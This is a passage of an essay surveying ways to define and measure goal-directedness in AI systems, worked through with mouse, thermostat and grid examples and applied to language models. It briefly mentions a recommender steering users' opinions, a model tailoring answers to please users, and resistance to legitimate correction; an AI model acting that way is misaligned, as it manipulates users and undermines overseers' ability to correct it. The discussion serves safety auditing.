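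where P(record | agent) is a weighted average over possible goals and P(record | device) a weighted average over possible rules. The idea comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that people treat something as having beliefs and desires when this helps to predict what it will do. The measure MEG also rests on prediction, but compares a goal with random behaviour.

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle that moves through a grid of walls and four coloured balloons. Under the device explanation, the triangle chooses each move based on its last move and whatever is directly in front of it, while under the agent explanation it heads for one of the balloons. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent explanation made its path about 940 times as probable as the device explanation did, so the probability that it was an agent was 0.999. When it ran in circles,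 the device explanation made its path hundreds of millions of times as probable as the agent explanation did. A triangle that took 66 steps to reach a balloon only 36 steps away still counted as an agent, because a device would rarely have reached the balloon at all.

### A one-bit choice and a rock in a pipe

Kenton and colleagues make two criticisms of this approach. When a system has only a few possible behaviours, a description of what it does is already so short that mentioning a goal cannot shorten it. The approach is also based only on what a system actually does, so it may count something as an agent merely because its behaviour happens to be optimal. Their example is a rock that is the right size to block a pipe. The rock would not change size if the pipe were wider, so it fails the adaptation test.

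The formulas that Orseau and colleagues used for the grid support the first criticism. Suppose a mouse goes right ten times in a row in the same situation. The device explanation, averaged over every possible rate of going right, gives this record a probability of 1/11. So does the explanation that the mouse wants to be on the right, averaged over every possible error rate. The two explanations give equal probabilities to every sequence of lefts and rights, so the probability that the mouse is an agent stays at 0.5 however long anyone watches it.

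A defender can reply that 0.5 is a fair answer, since this record doesn't favour either explanation, and that a more varied record would favour one of them. Suppose the mouse faces ten different combinations of ice and cheese, once each, and picks the better side every time. The probability of this record is (1/2)¹⁰, or 1/1024, if the mouse is a device with a separate reaction to each combination, and 1/11 if it has the goal of getting the cheese. The probability that the mouse is an agent is now 0.99. The Bayesian comparison can therefore use the same evidence as the adaptation test, provided the conditions are varied.

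The criticism about the rock depends on which goals the observer considers. Suppose the rock could have had any of 100 sizes. The device explanation gives its actual size a probability of 1/100. The goal of blocking the pipe gives it 1/2, so if the observer considers only this goal, the rock is an agent with probability 0.98. But the observer would have picked that goal after seeing the rock. If the observer instead considers 100 equally weighted goals, one for each size, the agent explanation also gives the actual size a probability of 1/100, and the probability that the rock is an agent falls to 0.5. A falling stone is even less likely to count as an agent, because "it wants to reach the ground" does not explain why its path is a parabola.

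Kenton and colleagues are still right that if the pipe never changes, no amount of watching would distinguish a lucky rock from one that an engineer chose for the job. The adaptation test could distinguish them because it depends on what would have happened with a different pipe. The Bayesian approach works on systems nobody can experiment on, but its results depend heavily on the list of hypotheses. In one run, the triangle set off for the magenta balloon, changed course and went to the green one. The method rated it almost certainly an agent if the list included agents that switch goals, and almost certainly a device if it did not.

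### Thermostats and frozen policies

Suppose someone alters a heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat still switches it on when the room is cold, so it fails the adaptation test and is not an agent. But if its designers had known that the heater would cool the room, they would have built a different thermostat. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. For Orseau and colleagues, the thermostat is a borderline case, because the rule "start heating when it is too cold" is about as simple as the goal "keep the room near the set temperature".

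The same reasoning applies to reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for good results. After training, developers usually freeze the system's weights, the numbers that determine its policy, or how it responds to each input. If the effects of its actions then change, the policy stays the same, though retraining would change it. The training process is therefore an agent, but the frozen policy generally is not.

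Orseau and colleagues, by contrast, count a frozen policy as an agent. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, includes a network that picks strong moves without searching ahead. A mechanical description of this network would be a long list of apparently arbitrary weights, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts its moves well.

One verdict concerns what would happen if the rules of the game changed, and the other concerns how to predict play under the present rules. The difference matters to an auditor because a frozen policy can fail the adaptation test and still pursue a harmful goal very effectively in the conditions it was trained for. Failing the test is therefore not evidence that the policy is safe. Kenton and colleagues advise including the creation process when the aim is to detect goal-directed behaviour.

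However, including the creation process makes it easy for a system to count as an agent. A door key together with its locksmith would be an agent, because the locksmith would have cut a different key for a different lock. Commenting on the post in which Kenton and colleagues announced the test, one reader objected that people think of agents as physical objects and would find it odd to include a system's history. Calling the key and locksmith together an agent is true, but misleading without the explanation that the locksmith does all the adapting.

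In *Agency from a causal perspective*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues ask how a system adapts and how fast, rather than giving a single yes or no on whether it is an agent. They use Dennett's distinction between adapting by evolution, by experience, by planning and by learning from others. A species may grow thicker fur over thousands of years, while a person who feels cold puts on a coat. On their approach, whether to count the process that created a system as part of how it adapts depends on the time available. Someone predicting how a deployed system will react to a sudden change should leave training out, since nobody will retrain it in time, but someone who wants to know what behaviour the training favoured should include it.

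### One agent or two

Many reinforcement learning systems consist of an actor and a critic. The critic predicts the reward for each available action, and the actor chooses the action with the highest predicted reward. The action affects the state of the world, which determines the reward. Kenton and colleagues treat the critic's prediction for the chosen action as the actor's utility, and the accuracy of that prediction as the critic's utility.

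Suppose action *a* earns 1 and action *b* earns 0, and then an experimenter swaps the rewards. If the experimenter holds the critic's predictions fixed, the actor still chooses *a*. If the experimenter holds the actor's rule fixed and lets the critic adapt, the critic learns to predict a higher reward for *b*. Because the critic responds to the rewards and the actor responds only to the critic's predictions, the test identifies them as two agents with different utilities.

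This result answers an objection that Paul Christiano raised in 2019 to a standard method for reading an agent's incentives off a graph. The system as a whole steers towards reward. But if the graph shows the critic as the only agent, which seems reasonable, the method wrongly implies that the system is not trying to influence the state or the reward, because neither lies on the path from the critic's prediction to its accuracy. Christiano concluded that the method might not be reliable.

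Kenton and colleagues instead blame the original graph, because it doesn't label the actor's choice as a decision. Their corrected graph doesn't give the right answer about incentives either, because it has two agents and the method works only for one. They leave a version for several agents to future work. They get the right answer from a coarser graph that treats the actor and critic as a single agent choosing actions for reward. The reader who commented on their post also preferred one agent, with the critic as part of the mechanism behind the actor's choice. The coarser graph seems better for a safety analysis, because the danger comes from what the actor and critic do together.

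Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure can miscount agents in other ways. It merges a person and a robot that share a utility into one agent. It can also miss an agent if the agent's choice affects its own payoff only by changing how someone else behaves.

| Case | Adaptation test | Agents and Devices: probability of being an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Rock that happens to block a pipe | Not an agent | 0.98 if blocking is the only goal considered, 0.5 with a goal for each size (derived) |
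| Mouse with a two-way choice | Agent | 0.5 if nothing varies, 0.99 after ten good choices in different conditions (derived) |
| Thermostat alone | Not an agent | Near 0.5 |
| Thermostat with its designers | Agent | Requires a record of the designers' behaviour |
| AlphaGo's frozen network | Not an agent (derived) | High |

### Reading beliefs from internal states

Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, instead consider machines with an internal state that changes with each input and determines the output. An interpretation assigns each internal state a belief, which consists of probabilities for the possible states of a hidden world. The interpretation is valid only if each input moves the machine to a state whose assigned belief is the one Bayes' rule requires, and the machine's output is the best action, given its belief, for some reward. An agent is then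 a machine together with such an interpretation.

In their example, the internal state is a number between 0 and 1, interpreted as the probability that a hidden world is in condition 1 rather than condition 2. Suppose the number is 0.5. According to the interpretation, the action the machine now takes leaves the world in condition 1 with probability 0.45. The machine then receives an input that has probability 0.9 in condition 1 and 0.4 in condition 2. Bayes' rule gives

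(0.45 × 0.9) / (0.45 × 0.9 + 0.55 × 0.4) = 0.648

and the machine's internal state does move from 0.5 to 0.648.

These beliefs have to be consistent but need not be correct. The hidden world and the reward are part of the interpretation, so whether the machine counts as an agent doesn't depend on its real surroundings or on how it was made. Biehl and Virgo point out that this disregard for how the machine was made distinguishes their definition from the adaptation test. A frozen policy can therefore count as an agent even when considered apart from its training process.

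If the definition were used as a yes-or-no test, almost anything would count as an agent. For any machine whose next state depends only on its current state and input, we can define the hidden world as a copy of the machine's state and reward the machine for doing exactly what it does. Even a rock then meets both conditions. Biehl and Virgo avoid claiming that the rock by itself is an agent, because they define the agent as the machine together with an interpretation. But someone must still decide which interpretations to take seriously.

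Testing a system against an interpretation chosen in advance is much stricter, perhaps too strict. Biehl and Virgo require exact Bayesian updating, so a system that only approximates it fails. Their approach also requires complete knowledge of the system's internal workings. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), from the same line of research, drops the internal states and interprets only outward behaviour.

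### How the choice of model changes the verdict

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that no system is an agent in itself, only relative to a frame. They use a four-part account of agency from biology and philosophy, and argue that each part requires a choice:

- An agent has a boundary. A person's stick could be inside it or outside.
- It is the source of its actions. Whether it is depends on which causal variables the model contains.
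- It has a goal. But even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° could have the goal of setting it to 20°, so someone has to say which goals are meaningful.
- It adapts. A fixed policy adapts if any change in output counts, but not if only a change in the rule counts.

The mouse example shows how much the choice of variables can matter. If the graph leaves out the payoff, the mouse still responds to changes in the ice, but its position becomes the utility, so the mouse appears to want to be on the right for its own sake. If the graph also leaves out the position, the mouse has nothing left to respond to, and the test finds no agent. Kenton and colleagues give a similar example in which a designer's blueprint determines a thermometer, which determines whether readings are correct. The thermometer is a chance variable if the graph includes all three, a decision if it leaves out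 the blueprint, and a utility if it leaves out the correctness of the readings.

Abel and colleagues cite the work on the adaptation test to support a stronger claim, that a system can count as an agent under one reasonable choice of variables but not under another. The thermometer example does not support this claim, because all three graphs contain an agent and only the labels change. Kenton expects that a coarser choice of variables would usually preserve whether there is any agent, though not necessarily how many, but has no results on this. The mouse example shows that this cannot hold for every choice, since leaving out the mouse's position and payoff removes the agent. MacDermott and colleagues give a more natural example, in which a man whose sprinkler is broken has no agency in a model of his sprinkler and his grass, but may have plenty in a model that includes walking around the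 garden.

Where to draw the line between mechanisms and ordinary variables is also partly a choice. Kenton and colleagues suggest treating whatever stays the same within one run as a mechanism. This works for a mouse that learns only between runs. The reader who commented on their post objected that a single event can lead people to change their policy mid-run, and that others may plan for this.

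Leaving out the mechanisms can hide a safety problem. In an example from Kenton and colleagues, a recommender system chooses content to maximise the clicks it predicts from a model of the user's original opinions. If the developers built the click predictor from data on how past users reacted, then a change in how people react to recommended content would change the predictor, and so the system's policy. The system is then influencing users' opinions in a goal-directed way. The ordinary graph is the same whether or not the predictor was built this way, and an earlier analysis of that graph had concluded that the system had no incentive to change users' opinions.

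Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame arbitrary, which seems too strong. An auditor who wants to know what a deployed system will do next week has good reasons to exclude its designers and include the people it can affect. Once the auditor has fixed the boundary, the variables and the period, the adaptation test has a definite result. Abel and colleagues' argument is also informal, and they leave a mathematical definition of a frame and a proof to later work. But it does show that the statement that a system "is an agent" is incomplete unless it specifies the frame.

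### Language models that learn of a change from the prompt

The choice of frame is harder to avoid with language models, because their weights are frozen but their behaviour depends on the whole prompt. Suppose a user tells a model that a command which used to copy files now deletes them, and the model changes its plan. If we define the model's policy as the rule that maps every prompt to an action, the policy has not changed and the model does not count as an agent, but if we define it as the rule the model follows after reading about the change, the policy has changed and the model does count as one.

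The second reading seems more faithful to the test. Kenton and colleagues count people as agents partly because it is easy to tell them, in ordinary language, that their actions will have different effects. One could equally describe a person as a fixed rule that turns a lifetime of experience into actions, but then no one would count as adapting to anything. If people count as adapting when they respond to what they are told, language models should too. MacDermott and colleagues similarly place language models among the systems that learn from others, partly because a prompt can teach them things.

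Recent theoretical work also gives reason to doubt that a system with frozen weights must have a frozen policy. In *Agentic In-Context Learning*, Wu, Wang and Yao (2026) study transformers, the type of network behind most language models, in settings where the network's own actions determine what it sees next. They construct networks with fixed weights that approximate learning algorithms over a limited number of steps, including algorithms that find the option with the highest reward by trial and error. They also train transformers to carry out three such procedures. A network like this can change its behavior during a single conversation while its weights stay fixed.

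*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) defines an agent as a map that assigns a policy to each way the world might work, so dependence on circumstances is part of the definition. This suits a trained model that behaves differently in different settings, but it doesn't replace the adaptation test. A map that assigns the same policy to every possible world also satisfies the definition, so a rock would count as an agent.

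Experiments with language models approximate the adaptation test. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (2026) tests seven models on computer tasks in which the goal stays the same but a change to the environment defeats a strategy that used to work. All the models did worse after the change, and those that did best on the original tasks did not reliably adapt best. Describing the change in the models' instructions recovered a substantial part of the loss, so the models evidently have more trouble discovering a change than responding to it. The condition with the added description is closest to the adaptation test, which assumes the system has information about the change.

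*Test-Time Adaptation for LLM Agents via Environment Interaction* (2025) describes a way to supply the missing knowledge. An agent explores a new environment before any user gives it a task, and a language model summarises how the environment responds to various actions and this summary is added to the prompt. In a web shopping example, an agent whose weights had not changed read about a calendar pop-up, then correctly predicted what its click would do and planned its next steps accordingly.

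Both experiments measure success at tasks, which isn't the same as adaptation. A model might change its plan for good reasons and still fail, or succeed because the new instruction hints at what to do. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) comes closer to examining what causes the behaviour. It alters a grid without making it harder, compares the agent's moves with the best ones, and probes the agent's activations for information about the goal. But finding this information would not show that the agent chose its moves because of their effects.

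A text version of the mouse could test that more directly. The experimenter would describe the ice and the cheese to the model, ask it to choose a side, and vary the description:

| What the model is told | Choice of a model that adapts |
|---|---|
| Cheese probably on the right, floor usually obeys the choice | Right |
| Cheese probably on the left, floor usually obeys the choice | Left |
| Cheese probably on the right, floor usually reverses the choice | Left |
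| Floor ignores the choice | The same wherever the cheese is |

The third description would identify a model that has only learned to go towards whatever the prompt says is desirable. The fourth checks for a terminal arrow, though a model could fail it by harmlessly pointing at the cheese, as the mouse with the habit did. Even a perfect score would show only that the model can act as an agent for a goal the experimenter has given it.

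To find goals the model has of its own, an auditor would have to vary effects that nobody asked it to pursue. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that a model which adapts its answers to a user's political views might have the goal of pleasing the user. To test this, the auditor could tell the model the user's views but add that the user will never see the answer. If the model believes this and still adapts its answer, it is probably doing so out of habit. If it stops, pleasing the user becomes a more plausible explanation.

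## Measuring how goal-directed a system is

The adaptation test gives a yes or no, but goal-directedness seems to come in degrees. A mouse that usually heads for the cheese seems more goal-directed than one that wanders, and an auditor may want to know which of two AI systems pursues a goal more strongly. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) propose a numerical measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). Like Orseau and colleagues, they follow Dennett in judging a goal by how well it predicts behaviour.

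### How MEG works

To compute MEG, an observer needs the system's policy, the options it chooses between, and a utility function it might be pursuing. The observer constructs a set of model policies that pursue this utility function with different degrees of success, and picks the one that best predicts the system's decisions. The score is how much better this model predicts them than a uniformly random guess would:

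MEG(π) = maxₘ E[ Σ_D ( log m(D | inputs) − log(1/n_D) ) ]

Here π is the system's policy, m is a model policy, D is a decision, and n_D is the number of options available at D. E is the average over what happens when the system follows π. The logarithms are natural, so the measure is in nats.

The model policies cover every level of success because a system can pursue a goal badly. But many policies can achieve the same level of success. Suppose the cheese is equally often on the left and the right, and a mouse that can see it finds it 80% of the time. The mouse might do equally well on both sides, or it might always find the cheese on the right but only 60% of the time on the left. Wanting cheese gives no reason to expect the second pattern. MacDermott and colleagues therefore use the policy with the highest entropy, the most random one that achieves the given success rate. This adds no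 assumptions beyond the goal and the level of success. For this mouse, that policy goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, whichever side it is on.

For a single decision, the model policy chooses each option with probability proportional to exp(β × expected utility). The number β sets how strongly it favours better options, and β = 0 means choosing at random. If the mouse gets 1 for finding the cheese and −1 otherwise, the best β is log 2, which makes the model go towards the cheese with probability 2 / (2 + 0.5) = 0.8. The score is then

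- average log probability under the model: 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50
- average log probability under a random guess: log 0.5 = −0.69
- MEG: −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19

A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, because the best model predicts every move with certainty and log 1 is 0. A mouse that moves at random scores 0.

A predictable system can still score 0. A mouse that always goes right finds the cheese only half the time, so assuming that it wants cheese doesn't help predict its moves. Bad luck after the decision doesn't lower the score. On the icy floor, a mouse that always chooses the side with the cheese slips a quarter of the time, but it still scores 0.69 because it makes the best choice available.

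### When the goal is unknown

An observer who doesn't know a system's goal can choose some target variables and take the highest MEG over all utility functions of those variables. If the only target is whether the mouse gets the cheese, the mouse can only prefer cheese, prefer no cheese, or be indifferent. The mouse that always goes right still scores 0. But if the target is the square where it ends up, it scores 0.69, because a preference for the right-hand square predicts every move.

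The score depends heavily on which variables are chosen as targets. If they include the system's own actions, every policy without randomness gets the maximum score, since some utility function rewards doing exactly what the system does. MacDermott and colleagues therefore say that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it outputs would not be very informative. If the observer leaves out the variable that the system optimizes for, the score can be misleadingly low. Smith and colleagues point out in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating are reasonable first guesses for animals. There is no comparable list for language models, and researchers disagree about whether they have drives at all.

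MacDermott and colleagues tried both versions of MEG in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid. The agent starts in one top corner and has to reach the other without entering the cliff squares along the top row, while wind sometimes pushes it towards them. They varied the size of the goal region and, separately, how often the agent moved at random. When the utility function was unknown, they trained a small neural network to find one that predicted the agent's moves well.

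| Policy | MEG, known utility | MEG, unknown utility |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal, goal of 1 square | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| Optimal, goal of 2 squares | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| Optimal, goal of 3 squares | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| Optimal, goal of 4 squares | 18.9 | 35.4 |
| 10% random moves | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 50% random moves | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 90% random moves | 0.008 | 0.091 |

A larger goal is easier to reach, so reaching it is weaker evidence that the agent was trying to. This is why the known-utility score mostly falls as the goal grows, though it rises slightly between three and four squares. The unknown-utility score stays high because the agent heads for the nearest goal squares, and a goal of only those squares predicts its moves better than the full goal does.

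With a goal of one square, the unknown-utility score is lower than the known one. It should be at least as high if the network can represent the true reward, but the search can get stuck, so its result is only a lower bound. The fall from 37.8 to 2.4 when a tenth of the moves are random is also surprisingly steep. This is probably because the model policies rarely make mistakes that lose a lot of reward, whereas the tested policy was as likely to move at random beside the cliff as anywhere else. If so, the score depends on the kind of mistakes an agent makes as well as their number.

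### Avoidance, size and fixed rules

A mouse that always avoids the cheese scores 0.69 on MEG, the same as one that always finds it. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that MEG measures how unlikely it is that the mouse's performance is an accident. As an alternative, they suggest making the score negative when a system does worse than random. An auditor looking for a harmful goal would need this signed version, since otherwise a system that carefully avoids the harm would score as high as one that seeks it.

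The maximum score also grows with the number of decisions and options. Over ten two-way choices, a perfect mouse scores 6.93 and one that succeeds 80% of the time scores 1.93. The 80% mouse scores almost three times as high as a perfect mouse that chooses only once. This makes sense if MEG measures the amount of evidence for a goal, but not if it measures how strongly a system pursues one. Dividing by the maximum would give 0.28 for the 80% mouse and 1 for the perfect mouse, however many choices they make.

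Even then, the score depends on how the observer lists the options. Suppose the observer splits "away from the cheese" into three directions. Choosing at random now leads to the cheese only a quarter of the time. A mouse that goes towards the cheese half the time, and picks evenly among the other directions the rest of the time, now scores 0.14 instead of 0.

A fixed lookup table can also get the maximum score. A mouse with the unchangeable rule "go to the side where the cheese is" scores the maximum, 0.69, but fails the adaptation test. If the floor starts to reverse its choices, the mouse never gets the cheese again, but its unsigned score is still 0.69.

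MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that MEG only measures how well a goal predicts behaviour under the conditions observed, and they leave an extension to interventions for later work. In the mouse example, varying the conditions is enough to distinguish the fixed rule from a mouse that adjusts. Suppose the floor moves the mouse in the direction it chose on half the trials and in the opposite direction on the others, and the mouse can see which floor it is on. The fixed rule finds the cheese half the time and scores 0, while a mouse that adjusts to the floor still scores 0.69.

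In an appendix, MacDermott and colleagues list several advantages of MEG over the adaptation test: it measures goal-directedness by degree, they have algorithms for computing it, and it doesn't require labeling variables as mechanisms. They note that the mouse example can be drawn with or without mechanism variables. The adaptation test finds an agent only in the version that has them, although they consider the two versions essentially the same model. But the label is informative because it separates reactions within a run from adjustments between runs. MEG ignores this difference, so it can't distinguish the fixed rule from a mouse that learned to find the cheese unless the observer varies the conditions.

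### A mouse with an unreliable nose

MEG also depends on what the observer treats as the input to a decision. Suppose a mouse has to find the cheese by smell, its nose points to the wrong side 20% of the time, and it always follows its nose. MacDermott and colleagues do not discuss this case, so both scores here are derived from their definition.

- **Smell as the input.** The mouse always goes where the smell seems to come from, which is the best it can do. It scores 0.69.
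- **True position of the cheese as the input.** The mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. It scores 0.19.

Both models correctly describe the same behaviour. The second leaves out the nose, so errors in the mouse's sense of smell look like a weaker drive to get the cheese. The first is better for finding out what the mouse is trying to do. An experiment can support it, because the mouse will follow the smell if we move the smell without moving the cheese. The second is good enough if we only want to predict where the mouse will go from where the cheese is.

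The same choice arises with language models. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B navigate grids described in text. They used a probe to decode a map of each grid from the model's activations, then compared the model's moves with the best moves on both the real grid and the decoded map. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded map. The researchers concluded that many of the failures came from an inaccurate internal map of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

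That conclusion is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. Overall, the moves fitted the decoded map slightly less well than the real grid, at about 83% against 87%. The fit improved when the researchers allowed several possible positions for the agent and the goal, but this also makes it easier for a move to count as right. When they changed the activations one layer at a time, at the points in the prompt where they had read the map, the model's moves did not change, so it may not have been using the decoded map.

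Levine (2026) notes in *Math for AI safety* that, without further assumptions, the same behaviour fits many combinations of a goal and a model of the world. A mouse that always walks away from the cheese may dislike cheese, or it may want cheese and believe that smells come from the opposite direction. In Levine's example, a drone with a harmless goal delivers a pizza into traffic because its map mislabels a highway. Levine thinks mathematicians still have to supply precise definitions of goals and beliefs.

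### Comparing performance with ability

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measure how fully a system uses the abilities it has. Their score is

GD = (actual performance − random performance) / (best performance with its abilities − random performance)

A score of 1 means the system makes full use of its abilities, and 0 means it does no better than chance. The mouse with the unreliable nose finds the cheese 80% of the time, which is the best it can do with that nose, so it scores (0.8 − 0.5) / (0.8 − 0.5) = 1.

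| Mouse | MEG | Ability-relative score |
|---|---|---|
| Always finds the cheese | 0.69 | 1 |
| Sees the cheese but goes towards it only 80% of the time | 0.19 | 0.6 |
| Moves at random | 0 | 0 |
| Always avoids the cheese | 0.69 | −1 |
| Always follows a nose that is wrong 20% of the time | 0.69 or 0.19 | 1 |
| Makes ten perfect choices | 6.93 | 1 |

The first four MEG scores follow directly from results by MacDermott and colleagues, and the rest of the table is derived. The ability-relative score handles avoidance and size better, but it requires the observer to decide what counts as an ability. The mouse with the unreliable nose would score 0.6 if we compared it with one that has a perfect nose. The fixed rule for finding cheese also scores 1, so this measure doesn't replace the adaptation test either.

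Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. The models worked with three to five simulated blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. There were four tasks:

- Information gathering: build the tallest tower possible from two blocks, using a measuring tool with errors of about 10%.
- Cognitive effort: given the heights, divide the blocks into two towers that are as equal as possible.
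- Plan and execute: do the same, but also build the towers, while 20% of actions go wrong at random and irrelevant text sometimes interrupts the task.
- Combined: measure the blocks, then plan and build the two towers.

To estimate a model's abilities, the researchers tested it on each step of a task separately. For the first task, they asked it to estimate the height of a single block and recorded its errors. They then simulated 10,000 attempts by an agent that made errors of this size but always chose the two blocks it thought were tallest. The average result was the best performance they expected from the model.

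Most models fell short of this standard on at least some tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each and wrote that it should probably measure them again, but didn't. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its performance, but not to the level its abilities allowed. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects a fairly stable property of the models.

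The score also differs from performance. No model did the full plan-and-execute task perfectly, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored very high because they built towers as well in that task as they did when building was the only step. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were nearly perfect when they only had to build, but no better than the others at the full task, so their scores were lower.

The main weakness is that a model that underuses its abilities as much in the ability tests as in the main task will look less able rather than less goal-directed. Suppose a mouse with a perfect nose follows it only 80% of the time, both when its nose is tested and when it searches for cheese. An observer would conclude that its nose is right 80% of the time and give it a goal-directedness score of 1. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes short tasks need less goal-directedness than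 long ones.

They also measure only pursuit of the goal in the prompt. A model trained to finish quickly may skip measurements because it is pursuing speed instead. When Arghal and colleagues put a useless key in the grid, GPT-OSS-20B picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of the model's non-optimal moves went towards the key. A score based only on the stated goal would count these moves as plain errors, although they seem to be aimed at the key.

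### Comparing random goals with random behaviour

*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) defines a measure that doesn't assume a particular goal. It compares two ways of generating a policy. The first chooses an action for each state at random. The second draws a random reward function and finds a policy that is optimal or nearly optimal for it. A policy's goal-directedness is the probability of getting it the second way divided by the probability of getting it the first way.

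The mouse has four fixed rules to choose from: towards the cheese, away from it, always left and always right. If the random rewards depend only on whether the mouse gets the cheese, going towards the cheese and going away from it are each optimal half the time. A random choice picks each rule a quarter of the time, so these two rules have a ratio of 2 and the others have a ratio of 0. If every combination of cheese position and move has its own reward, all four rules are equally likely to be optimal, and each has a ratio of 1. As with MEG, the result depends on what the goals are allowed to be about.

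In larger environments, calculating these probabilities directly is impractical, so Xu and Rivera train a classifier to guess how a policy was generated. If the classifier gives a probability of 0.8 that the policy came from a random reward function, the ratio is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. They also use a version in which only a few states have rewards, because such "sparse" goals are simpler and should favour policies that look further ahead.

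The results are mixed. In small random environments, the classifier's most useful feature was whether a policy stayed in the same state. In a taxi game, the researchers changed 70 to 80 actions in trained policies so that the taxi got stuck in loops, but the goal-directedness ratings stayed about the same. They took this as evidence that the classifiers were measuring something other than goal-directedness, such as how often the taxi stayed where it was.

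They also trained versions of the language model Llama-2-7B on mathematics problems, giving feedback on either every token (a word or piece of a word) or only a few. A classifier could distinguish the versions by their activations, even on a different set of problems. This shows that the type of feedback a model receives affects its activations. It doesn't show that the classifier detects goal-directedness without independent evidence that sparser feedback makes a model more goal-directed.

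Xu and Rivera compare their measure with an earlier one by the AI safety researcher Vanessa Kosoy, which is based on description length. Roughly, a policy scores high under Kosoy's measure if some goal has a short description but every policy that achieves it equally well needs a long one. This prevents an observer from explaining arbitrary behaviour with an equally complicated goal. But computing this measure requires searching over all possible utility functions, and Kenton and colleagues' objection about systems with few possible behaviours probably applies to it too.

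### Traits and optimisation

Older accounts of goal-directedness were less numerical. Xu and Rivera mention a 2020 account by the AI researcher Richard Ngo, in which agents share human-like traits such as self-awareness and planning. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a more recent version of this approach, the Functional Intentionality Test by Chiappetta and Mahari. They drew on American case law and philosophy to choose five traits: purpose, foresight, volition, temporal commitment and coherence. For purpose, a system gets level 0 if it only reacts, level 1 if it can restate a goal but is easily redirected, and level 2 if it keeps to a goal within a single context.

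A list of traits can show *how* a system pursues goals, which can't be seen from a single number. But evaluators must decide which traits to include and how to weigh them. The purpose scale also gives higher scores for resisting adversarial redirection. Evaluators would need to distinguish this from resistance to legitimate correction, which is a danger sign in an AI system.

Also in 2020, Alex Flint defined an optimising system as a physical system that tends to move towards a small set of target states from a much wider range of starting points, even when something disturbs it. A ball that rolls to the bottom of a bowl meets this definition, though few people would say it has a goal. The definition captures robustness, which MEG can miss. The mouse with the fixed rule still reaches the cheese if someone moves it, but not if the floor reverses its choices.

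*Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* proposes intervention-based tests to distinguish systems that store information about a goal and keep it stable from those that only appear to have goals. For example, a thermostat stores its set temperature, but a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl stores nothing about the bottom.

### Whether goal-directedness depends on the observer

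In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that a score shows only how well a formal model fits a system. They support this with several problem cases, which are worth testing separately.

In the first, a mouse searches a grid that contains no cheese. Every policy is equally good, so searching looks the same as wandering. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that the behavioural definition is too permissive, because any agent counts as directed towards anything outside its influence. But MEG gives every mouse in this grid a score of 0, and MacDermott and colleagues say that a lack of evidence for a goal does not show that there is none. A hungry mouse may well want cheese, but we can't tell that from its movements in this grid.

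The other two cases are a stone that cannot move and a mouse that ends up in a black hole whichever way it goes. MEG is again 0 for both if the utility depends only on where they end up. The ability-relative score, which Rajcic and Søgaard suggest might handle these cases better, is undefined for both, because the best possible performance equals random performance and the formula divides zero by zero.

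Their argument about granularity is stronger. A mouse that goes to the cheese may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just something yellow. If the cheese is the only yellow thing in the grid, MEG gives each of these goals the same score. Offering white cheese and a yellow sponge could separate some of them, but no experiment can separate all possible goals, so any claim about a system's goal is relative to the alternatives that someone has tested.

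Rajcic and Søgaard also consider two mice looking for the same cheese. Each mouse's best choice may depend on what the other does, and the amount of calculation grows exponentially with the number of decisions. This is a serious practical problem, but a quantity can be hard to calculate and still be objective. An observer can also hold one mouse's policy fixed and measure the other's goal-directedness, though the result may not hold once the first mouse adapts.

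Looking inside the system doesn't necessarily help. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from the raw weights which task a network had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. The researchers concluded that different networks can realise the same goal in very different ways. This is a good reason to doubt a universal goal detector based on weights, but weaker evidence against methods that use activations, since two networks can compute the same thing with their internal units in a different order.

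Their most general argument is that if goals are only tools for prediction, several descriptions of a system can be equally valid for different purposes. The mouse with the unreliable nose seems to confirm this, since it has two correct scores. But as with the frames that Abel and colleagues describe, the result is definite once observers fix the inputs, the options, the possible goals and the conditions. A different mouse could then get a different score, so the score carries information about the mouse. Observers can also test some of these choices by experiment, for example by moving the smell.

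Rajcic and Søgaard still see a place for measurement, but they would rather observe how agents behave in realistic simulations, without first deciding what their goals are. This could reveal dangerous behaviour that nobody thought to test for. However, the observer still has to make choices. Rajcic and Søgaard suggest looking for features such as persistence, and an observer can't say that an agent persists without saying what it persists in doing.

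## Finding out what proofs can and cannot settle

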